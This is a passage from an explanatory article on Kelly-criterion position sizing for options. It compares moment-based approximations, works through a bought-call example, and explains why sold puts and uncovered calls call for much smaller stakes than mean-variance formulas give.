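m₁ − fm₂ + f²m₃ − f³m₄ = 0.

For a single outcome, the slope is now 1 − y + y² − y³, which always decreases as y increases. The approximate growth curve has a single peak again, so a favourable bet always has exactly one solution. That solution may still be inaccurate, as the last row of the table shows.

### Comparing the formulas on four bets

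*Gaussian Approximation of Expected Utility* (Diamond and Gelles, 1999) uses the same three moments in a better way. It replaces the real distribution with the only two-outcome distribution that has the same mean, variance and skewness, then calculates expected utility for that. For a Kelly bettor, this means applying the exact two-outcome formula, f = (μ/σ²)/(1 − S² − S × skewness), to any bet. This method approximates the bet but uses the exact logarithm, which the third-order rule only approximates.

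In the next table, bets A and B are the mirror-image pair from the previous section, with equal means and variances but opposite skewness. The third bet gains 20 per cent with probability 0.95 and loses 90 per cent with probability 0.05. It comes from *On Feedback Control in Kelly Betting* (Hsieh, 2020), which prints the two probabilities the wrong way round. The fourth is the positively skewed bet from the previous section, which usually gains 5 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole stake.

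| Bet | m₁/m₂ | Third-order rule | Fourth-order rule | Two-outcome match | Exact fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (skewness +2.19) | 3.45% | 4.78% | 4.16% | 4.29% | 4.26% |
| B (skewness −2.19) | 3.45% | 3.02% | 2.96% | 2.95% | 2.94% |
| Hsieh's bet | 185% | 126% | 101% | 81% | 81% |
| Rare total loss | 190% | no solution | 101% | 360% | 81% |

For bet A, the third-order rule overshoots by about half a percentage point, while the mean-variance formula, at 3.47 per cent, is too low by 0.8 percentage points. Both errors reduce growth only slightly because the growth curve is flat near its peak. The third-order rule loses 1.3 per cent of the available growth and the mean-variance formula loses 3 per cent. The two-outcome match is almost exact for both A and B. It also works over a wider range than the third-order rule, giving an answer for Sinclair's trade up to a skewness of about 7.8.

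*When Harry Met Kelly*, a paper on formulas that use only the mean and variance, proposes an adjustment to the mean-variance fraction. When the interest rate is zero, the adjustment multiplies that fraction by one plus the expected return. This gives 4.17 per cent for both bets, which is close to A's exact fraction but far above B's. The paper cautions that treating a risk as a symmetric coin toss works less well the more skewed the risk is.

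The errors in the last two rows of the table are more serious. Hsieh's bet has a ruin bound of 111 per cent of wealth, and both m₁/m₂ and the third-order rule give fractions above it. A bettor who followed either would be bankrupt after the first loss. The fourth-order rule gives a fraction below the bound, but one that yields about 31 per cent less growth than the optimum.

Shortening the series always understates the damage from a loss. As wealth approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, but a polynomial stays finite. Hsieh suggests reducing any fraction above the ruin bound to the bound, but this doesn't solve the problem because ruin is still possible there.

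The two-outcome match is exact for Hsieh's bet, which has only two outcomes, but it is the least accurate formula for the bet with the rare total loss. That bet's large gain outweighs its large loss in the third moment, so the matching two-outcome bet has no disastrous outcome. None of the formulas in the table uses the ruin bound.

### Results for share indices

The formulas should be more accurate for broad share indices, whose returns are much closer to normal than option returns. *Bet Sizing With Skewed Returns* uses past returns on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Adding the skewness term lowers the growth-maximising leverage from 3.05 to 2.58 times wealth and the estimated growth rate from about 36 to about 31 per cent a year. The post attributes the change to the negative skewness of share returns.

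Using monthly US returns from 1926 to 2026, Whelan (2026) finds in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* that the third-order term instead raises the risky holdings of an investor with logarithmic utility. The increase is 13.7 per cent in a portfolio of shares and bonds and 5.5 per cent in a portfolio of ten industries.

Whelan's formula can raise the fraction above m₁/m₂ even when skewness is negative, because the term it adds depends on the raw third moment, m₃, which contains 3μσ² as well as skewness. The best portfolios in these data have monthly Sharpe ratios of about 0.17 and 0.18, so m₃ stays positive unless skewness is below about −0.5. Sharpe ratios are smaller when returns are measured over shorter periods, so the sign of m₃ then follows the sign of the skewness more closely.

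For portfolios of ordinary assets, adding terms for skewness and higher moments often makes little difference. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* reports that, on historical security returns, portfolios chosen by mean and variance were very close to those that maximise expected log utility, and in many cases virtually identical.

Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, compare approximations that use two, three and four moments to choose a portfolio for an investor with constant absolute risk aversion who can neither borrow nor sell short. They first divide the investor's money among share indices for North America, Europe and Asia. For the most risk-averse investor they consider, the portfolio weights differ from the exact ones by a total of 0.099 with two moments, 0.051 with three and 0.028 with four. Even the largest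 of these errors costs the investor almost nothing. When returns are further from normal, the two-moment portfolio can be far from the best one, but three or four moments give a good approximation.

The value of the extra terms also depends on the decision. *Justifying the Volatility of S&P 500 Daily Returns* (Brown, 2024) studies funds that multiply the index's daily return by a fixed number. The first two moments are nearly always enough to tell whether any such fund would have beaten an ordinary index fund after fees. Over periods of ten years or more, when they give the wrong answer, following it lowers log return by at most about 0.06 percentage points a year. Estimating how much a leveraged fund will return is harder, and here the third and fourth moments help noticeably, especially over short periods or with high leverage.

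Brown advises against using the higher-order terms for forecasts because the third moment depends mostly on a few extreme days. On 19 October 1987 the index fell by 20.5 per cent. A fund with threefold leverage would have lost 61.5 per cent, a change of −0.955 in the logarithm of wealth. The power series gives −0.804 with two terms, −0.882 with three and −0.917 with four. The extra terms make the approximation for that day more accurate, but nobody could have estimated them reliably beforehand.

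### When extra terms make the answer worse

The power series for log(1 + y) converges only if y is greater than −1 and no greater than 1. A gain of more than 100 per cent of wealth lies outside this range, and adding terms then makes the error grow without limit. Since y is the fraction of wealth staked times the return, a small stake keeps y within the range unless the return is very large. A bettor who stakes 5 per cent of wealth on an option stays within the range unless the option gains more than 20 times its premium.

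Hassett, Sears and Trennepohl (1982), in *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility*, consider an investor who puts everything into option-like assets. Their series is centred on the average final wealth, so it converges only for outcomes between zero and twice that average. They set the average at 1.2 times the initial investment, roughly the six-month figure for out-of-the-money options (those that would be worthless if they expired at today's share price).

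Suppose an asset returns 5.2 times the investment with probability 0.2 and 0.2 times with probability 0.8. The expected logarithm of wealth is −0.958. The approximation with two moments gives −1.207, which has the right sign, but adding the third moment, which accounts for skewness, changes the result to +1.108, which has the wrong sign.

Hassett and colleagues then imagine five such assets, exactly one of which pays off each year. An investor who holds all five in equal amounts is certain to gain 20 per cent, which makes the logarithm of wealth 0.182. The three-moment approximation ranks this safe portfolio below a single asset chosen at random, because it gives large gains far too much weight. Jondeau and Rockinger also warn that the range of convergence may be too narrow for options, though it is probably wide enough for unleveraged shares and bonds.

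The approximation works much better for the same asset if the bettor can choose how much to stake. The Kelly fraction is 6.0 per cent, and the third-order rule gives 6.4 per cent. At stakes this small, even the large gain adds only about a quarter to wealth, which is well within the range where the series converges.

Economists have disagreed about whether adding terms makes the approximation more accurate. Loistl argued in 1976 that the two-moment approximation was poor but still better than any longer series. Hassett and colleagues replied that his examples included returns outside the range where the series converges, and that extra terms improve the approximation inside that range. But Jondeau and Rockinger cite examples from Hlawitschka's *The Empirical Nature of Taylor-Series Approximations to Expected Utility* (1994) in which an extra term makes the approximation worse even though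 the full series converges.

Both observations can be correct. For any single return within the range, each extra term brings the series closer to the true logarithm. But a growth rate is an average over many returns, and the errors from omitting different terms may offset one another. If the third and fourth terms nearly cancel, stopping after the second is more accurate than stopping after the third.

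With lognormal payoffs, which the standard models of share prices assume, the series of moments for the growth rate diverges at any stake above zero. Consider an asset with an expected gain of 10 per cent whose final value has a logarithm with a standard deviation of 1. At a stake of 5 per cent, the first six terms of the series are 0.0050, −0.0026, 0.0008, −0.0008, 0.0020 and −0.0145. The sixth is almost three times as large as the first in absolute value, and later terms grow faster still. The third-order rule has no solution for this asset, although the growth rate itself is finite and has an ordinary peak. A call option on such an asset has the same kind of upper tail, so its series also diverges.

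Fahrenwaldt and Sun, in *Expected utility approximation and portfolio optimisation*, prove that when prices are lognormal and investors have power utility, a higher-order polynomial does not necessarily approximate expected utility better. Power utility has the logarithm as a limiting case. Garlappi and Skoulakis (2011), in *Taylor series approximations to expected utility and optimal portfolio choice*, find that the expansion works better if one first transforms skewed returns to reduce the skew.

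### When the variance is infinite

All these formulas require finite moments. Some models of extreme gains have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite even though the mean is finite. The mean-variance formula divides the edge by the variance, so for these models it gives a stake of zero.

The exact Kelly fraction can still be positive when the variance is infinite. Suppose a contract costs 1 and always pays at least 0.4, and the probability that it pays more than y is (0.4/y)^1.5 for any y above 0.4. The average payoff is 1.2, so the edge is 20 per cent, but the variance is infinite. Solving the first-order condition gives a Kelly fraction of about 5.1 per cent. Very large gains make the variance infinite, but they add little to the growth rate because the logarithm rises slowly.

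A trader who estimates the variance from past results might not notice that the true variance is infinite, since any finite record has a finite variance. The estimate depends heavily on the largest gain so far and tends to grow as the record lengthens. The mean-variance fraction therefore drifts towards zero even if the odds never change, and one very large win can sharply reduce the recommended stake.

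## How is the fraction calculated for an option you buy?

The Kelly fraction for a bought option depends on the possible share prices at expiry, the probability of each, and the premium. A spreadsheet can calculate the fraction without using the variance or the skewness. The hard part is choosing the probabilities, which must be the buyer's own estimates, not those implied by option prices.

### The procedure

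*Optimal Option Portfolio Strategies* (Faias and Santa-Clara, 2017) sets out a method for choosing a portfolio of options to hold until expiry. Adapted to a Kelly bettor who buys a single option, the method has five steps.

1. Choose a distribution for the price of the underlying asset at expiry. This can be a short list of prices with probabilities or thousands of simulated prices.
2. Turn each price S into a payoff. With a strike price of K, a call pays S − K or zero, whichever is larger, and a put pays K − S or zero.
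3. Divide each payoff by the premium and subtract 1 to get the net return, X.
4. Solve the first-order condition, E[X/(1 + fX)] = 0, for f.
5. Calculate the growth rate at that fraction and at several fractions on either side. This confirms that the answer is a peak and shows how much growth a larger or smaller stake would lose.

For the first step, Faias and Santa-Clara draw at random from monthly S&P 500 returns since 1950, adjusted to the current level of volatility. The only option data they need are today's premiums, because the share price at expiry determines the payoff. They therefore don't have to estimate the distribution of option returns from past option trades. Their option records began only in 1996, which they consider too short a history for that.

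The premium in the third step should be the price at which the buyer can actually trade. Faias and Santa-Clara report that the gap between the buying and selling prices averages 5 per cent of the premium for options with a strike near the current share price, and 10 per cent for out-of-the-money options.

For the fourth step, *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (Byrnes and Barnett, 2018) writes the first-order condition as an integral that covers any continuous distribution of prices. The paper notes that the exact integral needs numerical methods even for an ordinary share with lognormal prices. *Optimal Geometric Mean Returns of Stocks and Their Options* (Zhang, 2012) avoids the first-order condition by calculating the growth rate for a grid of fractions and picking the fraction with the highest rate.

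### A worked example

Suppose a share trades at 100 and a call with a strike price of 100 costs 5. The table gives one buyer's beliefs about the price at expiry and the resulting net returns. The last two columns show what 100 of wealth becomes with the best position in the call and with the best position in the share.

| Share price at expiry | Probability | Call payoff | Net return on premium | Wealth with calls | Wealth with shares |
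|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 | 90.1 | 79.0 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| 110 | 0.25 | 10 | +1 | 109.9 | 110.5 |
| 120 | 0.10 | 20 | +3 | 129.6 | 121.0 |
| 140 | 0.05 | 40 | +7 | 169.2 | 142.0 |

The call loses the whole premium at three of the six prices, which have a combined probability of 0.60. The first-order condition is therefore

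−0.60/(1 − f) + 0.25/(1 + f) + 0.30/(1 + 3f) + 0.35/(1 + 7f) = 0.

Each numerator is a probability multiplied by a net return. At f = 0 the left-hand side is 0.30, the edge. It falls to 0.127 at a stake of 5 per cent, 0.058 at 7.5 per cent and −0.003 at 10 per cent. It crosses zero between the last two stakes, and narrowing that interval gives a Kelly fraction of 9.88 per cent.

The mean-variance formula gives 0.30/4.11, or 7.3 per cent, which is too low because the call's returns have a skewness of +1.9. The third-order rule from the previous section has no solution for this call.

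| Share of wealth spent on the call | Growth per round |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04% |
| 7.3% | 1.26% |
| 9% | 1.33% |
| 9.9% | 1.34% |
| 11% | 1.32% |
| 15% | 1.05% |
| 20% | 0.25% |
| 30% | −2.77% |

Using the mean-variance formula loses only about 6 per cent of the available growth. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 21 per cent.

A stake of 9.9 per cent of the buyer's wealth buys calls on shares worth nearly twice that wealth. The stake loses money in 60 per cent of rounds. The chance that the next five rounds all lose is about 8 per cent, and those losses would reduce the buyer's wealth by 41 per cent.

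If the buyer could hold only the share, the Kelly fraction would be about 105 per cent, so the buyer would borrow a little to invest. Growth would be 1.03 per cent per round, compared with 1.34 per cent for the call. The shares would lose 21 per cent of wealth in the worst case, more than twice as much as the calls, but nothing if the price stayed at 100.

In *The Kelly Criterion*, Vince (2010) warns traders not to confuse the multiple of their account that solves Kelly's problem with the fraction of the account at risk. For the shares in this example, the multiple is 1.05 and the fraction at risk is 0.21. These numbers describe the same position in different units, although Vince argues that only the fraction at risk can be growth-optimal. For the bought call, the two are equal because the buyer can lose the entire premium.

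The fraction is sensitive to the price paid and to the rarest outcome. If the buyer pays 5.125 for the call, the fraction falls from 9.9 to 9.0 per cent. If the 5 per cent probability assigned to a share price of 140 were moved to 120, making 120 the highest possible price, the fraction would halve to 4.9 per cent. A distribution that omits or misjudges the far tail can therefore give a badly wrong stake for a call, even if it describes ordinary price movements well.

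### Where the edge comes from

The call costs 5, and the buyer expects it to pay 6.50 on average. The buyer disagrees with the market in two ways, expecting the share price to rise to 102 on average and to move more than the premium implies. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard model for pricing options, gives a premium of 5 if the share's logarithmic return has a standard deviation of about 12.5 per cent over the life of the option. This is the call's implied volatility for the period. The buyer's own distribution has a standard deviation of 13.7 per cent.

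Lowering all six prices by 2 removes the expected rise, or drift, without changing their spread, and the expected payoff falls to 5.70. The original expected payoff exceeds the premium by 1.50, so 0.80 of that excess comes from drift and 0.70 from the shape and spread of the distribution.

A buyer who expected no drift would still spend 4.7 per cent of wealth on the call, for growth of 0.31 per cent, and would not buy the share. If the call instead cost 5.70, the original buyer's only edge would come from the drift. The Kelly fraction would then be 5.2 per cent and growth 0.35 per cent, well below the 1.03 per cent from the share. Growth increases roughly with the square of the edge, so it is much higher when the buyer benefits from both the drift and the lower price.

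Zhang's simulations vary only the drift of the share price. The share starts at 100 with a volatility of 40 per cent, and the one-year call has a strike price of 90. The Black–Scholes premium depends on volatility but not on drift, so it is the same whatever the buyer expects the share to do. But the best stake on the call rises from 5 to 15 to 25 per cent of wealth as the expected rise in the logarithm of the share price goes from 5 to 10 to 15 per cent.

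Zhang proves that a share and its call offer the same maximum growth if the share can end at only two prices, and concludes from simulations that this is approximately true for a continuous range of prices. But the simulated growth rates include 10 per cent interest on cash. The call's growth is 0.113 against the share's 0.117 in the middle case, and 0.143 against 0.151 in the case with the highest drift. Cash alone would earn 0.095, and the call's growth above that is about 18 per cent lower than the share's in the middle case and 14 per cent lower in the high-drift case. A buyer who agrees with the market about volatility and is optimistic only about the share's direction would therefore have done better with the share in both cases.

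A call can have a positive edge even if it is correctly priced. *Expected Option Returns* (Coval and Shumway, 2001) shows that, under mild assumptions, calls have higher expected returns than the underlying share, and that these returns rise with the strike price. Puts have expected returns below the interest rate. Investors demand compensation for the risk of holding shares, and a call magnifies both the risk and the compensation. The higher expected return does not by itself justify a large stake, because the variance is also higher.

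### Why pricing probabilities cannot serve as beliefs

Analysts often work backwards from option prices to a set of probabilities for the share price. These are usually called risk-neutral probabilities. With an interest rate of zero, they make the expected payoff of every asset equal to its price. In the example, probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.24, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.02 for the six share prices reproduce both the share price of 100 and the premium of 5. (Other sets do so too, since two market prices are not enough to determine six probabilities.)

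If the probabilities used in the Kelly calculation already assume that the option's price is fair, the edge and the Kelly fraction will both be exactly zero, even if the option is actually underpriced or overpriced.

The probabilities implied by option prices also aren't neutral forecasts. Figlewski (2012) explains in *What is Risk Neutral Volatility?* that the real-world distribution of share returns includes compensation for risk. Black–Scholes and most later models instead use modified probabilities to price options as if investors were indifferent to risk. If investors will pay extra for a contract that pays off in a crash, the modified probability of a crash is higher than the actual probability.

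The Minneapolis Fed's *Optimal Outlooks* describes market-based probabilities as weights that financial markets assign to possible events, and recommends them to policymakers who must trade off benefits in one future against benefits in another. A Kelly bettor needs actual frequencies instead, because long-run growth depends on how often each outcome occurs. Faias and Santa-Clara therefore simulate from the index's historical behaviour rather than from the risk-adjusted distribution.

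An online calculator from the vendor FlashAlpha finds the Kelly fraction by integrating an option's payoff over a lognormal distribution, with the user's expected return as the drift and the implied volatility as the volatility. These inputs match the beliefs of a trader who disagrees with the market only about direction. But a trader who buys an option because its implied volatility looks too low has to use their own volatility forecast instead, or the calculation will leave out the reason for the trade.

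### The average-win/average-loss shortcut

Many traders use a simpler formula based on their past results. TurtleTrader's *The Kelly Formula* gives it as W − (1 − W)/R, where W is the proportion of trades that won and R is the average win divided by the average loss. It treats every win as the average win and every loss as the average loss, then applies the two-outcome Kelly formula. The result is the fraction of wealth the trader would lose on an average losing trade. The fraction to stake is that result divided by the average loss per unit staked.

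In a reply to Vince, Phil McDonnell calls all such formulas "dead wrong" because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Any error from the shortcut makes the fraction too large.

To prove this, take any stake f between zero and the ruin bound and write h(x) = x/(1 + fx). The second derivative of h is −2f/(1 + fx)³, which is negative, so h is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over a group of outcomes is never greater than the function of the group's average. Applying this separately to the gains and to the losses gives

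E[h(X)] ≤ p × h(average gain) + q × h(−average loss),

where p and q are the probabilities of a gain and a loss. The left-hand side is the true slope of the growth curve, and the right-hand side is the slope that the shortcut assumes. At the true Kelly fraction the left-hand side is zero, so the right-hand side is zero or positive. The shortcut's growth curve is also a single hump, so its peak is at the true Kelly fraction or to the right of it. For a favourable bet, the two peaks coincide only if all the gains are equal and all the losses are equal.

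The table applies the shortcut to the call and to bets A and B, the mirror-image pair used earlier to isolate skewness.

| Bet | Shortcut | Kelly fraction | Growth using the shortcut | Growth at the Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-price call | 13.3% | 9.9% | 1.20% | 1.34% |
| Bet A (skewness +2.19) | 6.7% | 4.26% | 0.29% | 0.40% |
| Bet B (skewness −2.19) | 5.5% | 2.94% | 0.01% | 0.31% |

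For the call and bet A, every losing outcome loses the whole stake, so averaging changes only the gains. It spreads one very large gain over all the winning outcomes, where it would add more to growth. For bet B, averaging combines a loss of 6.6 times the stake with a more frequent loss of 0.6 times the stake into an average loss of 2.6 times the stake. The resulting fraction is nearly twice the correct one, and betting it eliminates almost all the growth.

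In *Kelly's Criterion for Option Investment*, Shonkwiler applies the shortcut to 75 credit spreads, positions in which the trader sells one option and buys a cheaper one to limit the loss. Sixty-six gained an average of $659 and nine lost an average of $1,799, which gives a fraction of 55.2 per cent. Treating the largest loss, $2,837, as a separate outcome lowers this to 45.8 per cent.

The two percentages exaggerate the change because the first is based on the average of all nine losses and the second on the $1,669 average of the other eight. In a $100,000 account, they correspond to about 30.7 and 27.4 spreads, a reduction of 11 per cent. Even with 27.4 spreads, another loss as large as the worst in the record would take 78 per cent of the account.

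The shortcut cannot be too low, so it is still useful as an upper limit. A similar argument gives a simpler limit for any option bought and held to expiry: the share of wealth spent on it should be smaller than the probability that it pays anything, which is 40 per cent for the call in the example. The argument groups the outcomes into total losses and everything else. Tepelyan and Lam observe that when a losing bet takes the whole stake and all wins are equal, the Kelly fraction is always below the probability of winning. By Jensen's inequality, unequal wins can only lower the fraction.

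### Rounding to whole contracts

A buyer usually cannot spend exactly the Kelly fraction because option contracts come in whole numbers. If each contract covers 100 shares, the call in the example costs $500. A buyer with $20,000 would ideally spend $1,976, enough for 3.95 contracts.

One common rule is to round down, as a position-sizing script on the charting site TradingView does for futures contracts. Here that would mean buying three contracts, or 7.5 per cent of wealth, for growth of 1.27 per cent. Four contracts, or 10 per cent of wealth, would give almost the full 1.34 per cent. Because the growth curve has a single peak, the best whole number is always one of the two on either side of the exact answer, so you only need to compare the growth rates for those two.

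Rounding matters more in small accounts. For a buyer with $4,000, the Kelly stake is $395, less than the price of one contract, so rounding down would mean not trading. Buying one contract, at 12.5 per cent of wealth, gives growth of 1.26 per cent and is better than buying none if the probabilities are right. A buyer with less than about $2,370 should stay out despite the 30 per cent edge, because a single contract would exceed the 21 per cent of wealth at which growth falls to zero.

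### Many all-or-nothing bets at once

Traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket can bet on many all-or-nothing contracts at once. Since all the stakes come out of the same wealth, the best stake on one contract depends on the others.

A bettor who places two independent copies of Ferguson's gamble, which wins even money with probability 2/3, one after the other should stake a third of current wealth each time. If both bets settle at the same time, with a fraction f of wealth staked on each, wealth changes by a factor of 1 + 2f with probability 4/9 and 1 − 2f with probability 1/9, and otherwise stays the same. The best stake is 30 per cent on each. Growth from the pair is 0.107, compared with 0.113 when the bettor can adjust the second stake after seeing the first result.

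The adjustment is much smaller when edges are small. Long (2026), in *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics*, proves that each stand-alone fraction then shrinks by a proportion approximately equal to the sum of the other bets' squared Sharpe ratios. With two of Thorp's 53 per cent coins, the fraction bet on each falls only from 6 to 5.98 per cent. With a hundred coins, the same rule gives a reduction of more than a third, so the adjustment matters for a bettor with many positions.

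Finding the exact stakes for many bets is difficult because N bets that can each win or lose have 2^N joint outcomes. Ten bets have 1,024 and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Tepelyan and Lam report that direct calculation becomes impractical beyond about 24 bets. Their method for independent bets avoids listing the outcomes. Measured as a multiple of starting wealth, final wealth is

W = w₀ + c₁I₁ + c₂I₂ + … + c_N I_N,

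where w₀ is the cash held back, cᵢ is the amount bet i pays if it wins, and Iᵢ is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The logarithm can be written as an integral,

log W = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−t) − e^(−tW))/t dt.

To find the growth rate, it is then enough to know the average of e^(−tW) for each value of t. The exponential turns the sum in W into a product, and because the bets are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

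E[e^(−tW)] = e^(−tw₀) × ∏ [(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢe^(−tcᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the probability that bet i wins. For a hundred bets, this is a product of a hundred simple factors for each t. A computer evaluates it at a range of values of t, adds up the integral and adjusts the stakes until growth stops rising. On synthetic problems with ten bets, for which Tepelyan and Lam could also list every outcome, the maximum growth rates from the two methods differed by less than one part in two million. The new method can handle hundreds of bets.

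Tepelyan and Lam also show how to check whether a small selection of the bets is good enough. The best growth from any n of the bets is a lower bound on what the whole set can achieve. For an upper bound, they rank the bets by expected return and replace the nth with a safe asset that has the same expected return. This change can only help the bettor. Every bet further down the list has a lower expected return than the safe asset, so the bettor drops it, leaving only n − 1 risky bets to solve for. If the two bounds are close, the bets left out could add little. In their tests, choosing the n bets with the highest stand-alone growth worked almost as well as the slower method of trying each possible addition in turn.

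The method requires the bets to be independent, and Tepelyan and Lam leave correlated bets to future work. This seriously limits its use for options on shares, which often gain or lose together. Simulation like Faias and Santa-Clara's can handle correlated options because each simulated scenario gives a return for every option at once. Its accuracy depends on having enough scenarios to represent rare outcomes.

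The calculation is harder when bettors find many favourable bets but can place only a few, often because they must enter each one by hand. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bets from a hundred, and each choice has its own best set of stakes. *Log-Optimal Portfolio Construction for Binary Options with Combinatorial Constraints* (Decary, Bergman and Zou, 2025) derives an upper bound on the growth that any collection of independent bets can achieve. Its algorithm uses this bound to search for the best collection without calculating the best stakes for every one.

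## Why do sold options call for smaller positions than the usual formula gives?

The mean-variance formula accounts for an option seller's rare large losses only through the variance, which understates how much those losses reduce long-run growth. For an option that usually expires worthless, the formula can recommend a position so large that the seller would lose nearly all their wealth in one bad outcome.

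### The ruin bound

If a seller's worst outcome loses L times the stake, the ruin bound is 1/L of the seller's wealth. The logarithm of wealth falls by 0.69 after a 50 per cent loss, 2.3 after a 90 per cent loss and 4.6 after a 99 per cent loss. It falls without limit as the loss approaches 100 per cent, so no number of ordinary gains can make up for a total loss, however unlikely that loss is.

Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, prove a general version for any bet whose returns have a finite average size. Above the bound, wealth has a positive probability of falling to zero or below, where they set the logarithm to minus infinity. The other outcomes can add only a finite amount because log(1 + y) is never greater than y, so the growth rate is minus infinity.

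A sold put loses the most when the share price falls to zero. With a strike price K and a premium c, the seller then loses K − c, so L = (K − c)/c. The *Key Information Document* (2023) from OCC, the clearing house for US listed options, uses a put with a strike price of $45 and a premium of $5. The worst loss is $40, eight times the premium, so the ruin bound is 12.5 per cent of wealth.

At that bound, the seller has $40 of wealth for each share covered by the puts. The $5 premium brings this to $45, exactly enough to buy the share at the strike price. Traders call such a put cash-covered. A seller with less cash can go bankrupt if the company fails.

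Hsieh and colleagues extend the proof to simultaneous bets, whose combined worst loss must not exceed the bettor's wealth. Someone selling puts on ten companies that could all fail in the same period therefore has to keep the total loss from ten failures within their wealth, even if the failures are independent and the chance of all ten is minute.

### A put that gains 1 or loses 49

Suppose a company's share price will either stay above 50 or fall to zero, and a put with a strike price of 50 sells for 1. The seller gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 49 with probability 0.01. The edge is 0.99 − 0.49 = 0.50, and the variance is 24.75.

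The mean-variance formula gives 0.50/24.75, or 2.02 per cent. The exact two-outcome formula gives 0.50/49, or 1.02 per cent. The ruin bound is 1/49, or 2.04 per cent, so the mean-variance stake is just below the size at which a single loss would bankrupt the seller.

| Premium received, as a share of wealth | Wealth lost if the company fails | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | 24.5% | +0.21% |
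| 1.02% (Kelly fraction) | 50% | +0.31% |
| 1.50% | 73.5% | +0.15% |
| 1.63% | 80% | 0 |
| 2.02% (mean-variance formula) | 99% | −2.6% |
| 2.04% (ruin bound) | 100% | minus infinity |

At the mean-variance stake, each win raises wealth by 2 per cent, so it takes 230 wins to recover from one loss, but on average there are only 99 wins for each loss. At the Kelly fraction, 69 wins are enough. For a 99 per cent loss, the first two terms of the power series give a fall in the logarithm of about 1.5, but the true fall is 4.6. The mean-variance formula therefore predicts growth of about half a per cent per round at a stake that destroys wealth.

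This error can stay hidden for a long time. A seller using the mean-variance stake has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 rounds without a loss, and would then have more than seven times their starting wealth. If the company failed in the hundredth round after 99 wins, they would have 7 per cent of their starting wealth, while a seller using the Kelly stake would have 137 per cent.

For even-money bets with a small edge, growth falls to zero at about twice the Kelly fraction. For the sold option here, it falls to zero at 1.6 times the Kelly fraction, so the seller has less room for error.

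A bought contract that costs 1 and pays 18 with probability 1/12 has the same edge (0.50) and variance (24.75) as the sold put, but its Kelly fraction is 2.94 per cent, nearly three times as large.

Hsieh and colleagues write the Kelly fraction for this kind of bet as

f* = [1 − ε(1 + L)]/L,

where ε is the probability of the loss and the gain is 1. The seller breaks even when ε is 1/(1 + L), which is 2 per cent for the put. The share of wealth left after a loss is

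1 − f*L = ε(1 + L),

the actual probability of the loss divided by the break-even probability. The put's loss is half as likely as the break-even rate, so a Kelly seller arranges to keep half their wealth. The same formula shows how much depends on the estimate of ε, since the edge disappears if the true probability is 2 per cent instead of 1.

As the loss becomes less likely, the Kelly fraction approaches the ruin bound, while the mean-variance fraction goes past it. If the company had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, the Kelly fraction would be 1.53 per cent and the mean-variance formula would give 6.0 per cent, nearly three times the ruin bound.

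### Uncovered calls

A sold call is uncovered if the seller does not own the shares. The possible loss then has no limit. If the share price has some chance of exceeding any given level, every positive stake has some chance of bankrupting the seller. The ruin bound is therefore zero, and so is the Kelly fraction for an uncovered call on its own, however high the premium.

This applies even in the lognormal model, where very large price rises are extremely rare. For example, a call with a strike price of 100 might sell for a premium of 5 when the share trades at 100 and has a volatility of 12.5 per cent over the option's life. A seller who receives premiums worth 1 per cent of wealth goes bankrupt if the share ends above 605. The probability of this in the model is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, but that is enough to make the growth rate minus infinity.

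Hsieh and colleagues consider such results too conservative. The Kelly fraction for a normal distribution is zero because its losses have no limit. But when they take a million samples from a normal distribution whose mean is four times its standard deviation, the best fraction for those samples is about 90 per cent. They also argue that when a large loss is rare enough, it is common sense to "bet the farm", as a trader would if their records contained only wins.

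The objection is reasonable for the 1 in 10⁴⁷ event, which no practical decision should depend on. It is much weaker for a sold put, where a trader's records may contain only wins because the company has not failed yet. A seller who collected premiums equal to their entire wealth on the 49-to-1 put would owe 48 times that wealth after one failure.

One response is to ignore the most extreme losses when setting the limit. Vlasiuk (2025), in *Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals*, caps the fraction at 1 divided by the value-at-risk, the loss that a bettor exceeds only with some small chosen probability. The cap depends heavily on that probability. At a level of 5 per cent, the value-at-risk for the 49-to-1 put shows no loss, because the seller makes money 99 per cent of the time. At 0.5 per cent, the value-at-risk is the loss of 49, and the cap equals the ruin bound. For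 an uncovered call, losses beyond the value-at-risk still make the growth rate minus infinity unless the seller also leaves them out of the calculation.

### Spreads and covered positions

A seller can also reduce the largest possible loss with a spread. Someone who sells a call with a strike price of 110 and buys one with a strike price of 120 can lose at most 10 minus the net premium. If the net premium is 2, the worst loss is 8, or four times the stake, and the ruin bound rises from zero to 25 per cent.

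The contract terms cap the loss on a sold spread at the gap between the strike prices less the net premium. A record of past trades may not include a loss that large, so a seller should use this cap instead of the largest recorded loss, which Shonkwiler used.

A spread does not always improve the odds. Suppose the seller of the 49-to-1 put also buys a put with a strike price of 40. Both puts pay out only if the company fails, and the second then pays four-fifths as much as the first, so a consistent market would price it at 0.80. The net premium is 0.20 and the worst loss is 9.80, which is still 49 times the premium. The spread is the same bet at a fifth of the size, and selling five times as many recreates the original position. A cap improves the bet only if the outcomes it removes would reduce growth more than paying for the protection does.

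In a covered call, the seller owns the share and can deliver it if the buyer exercises the option. If the share costs 100 and the call has a strike price of 110 and a premium of 2, the seller's net outlay is 98. The seller makes 12 at any share price above 110 and loses at most 98, if the share becomes worthless. Selling the call limits the gain on the share without adding a new way to go bankrupt.

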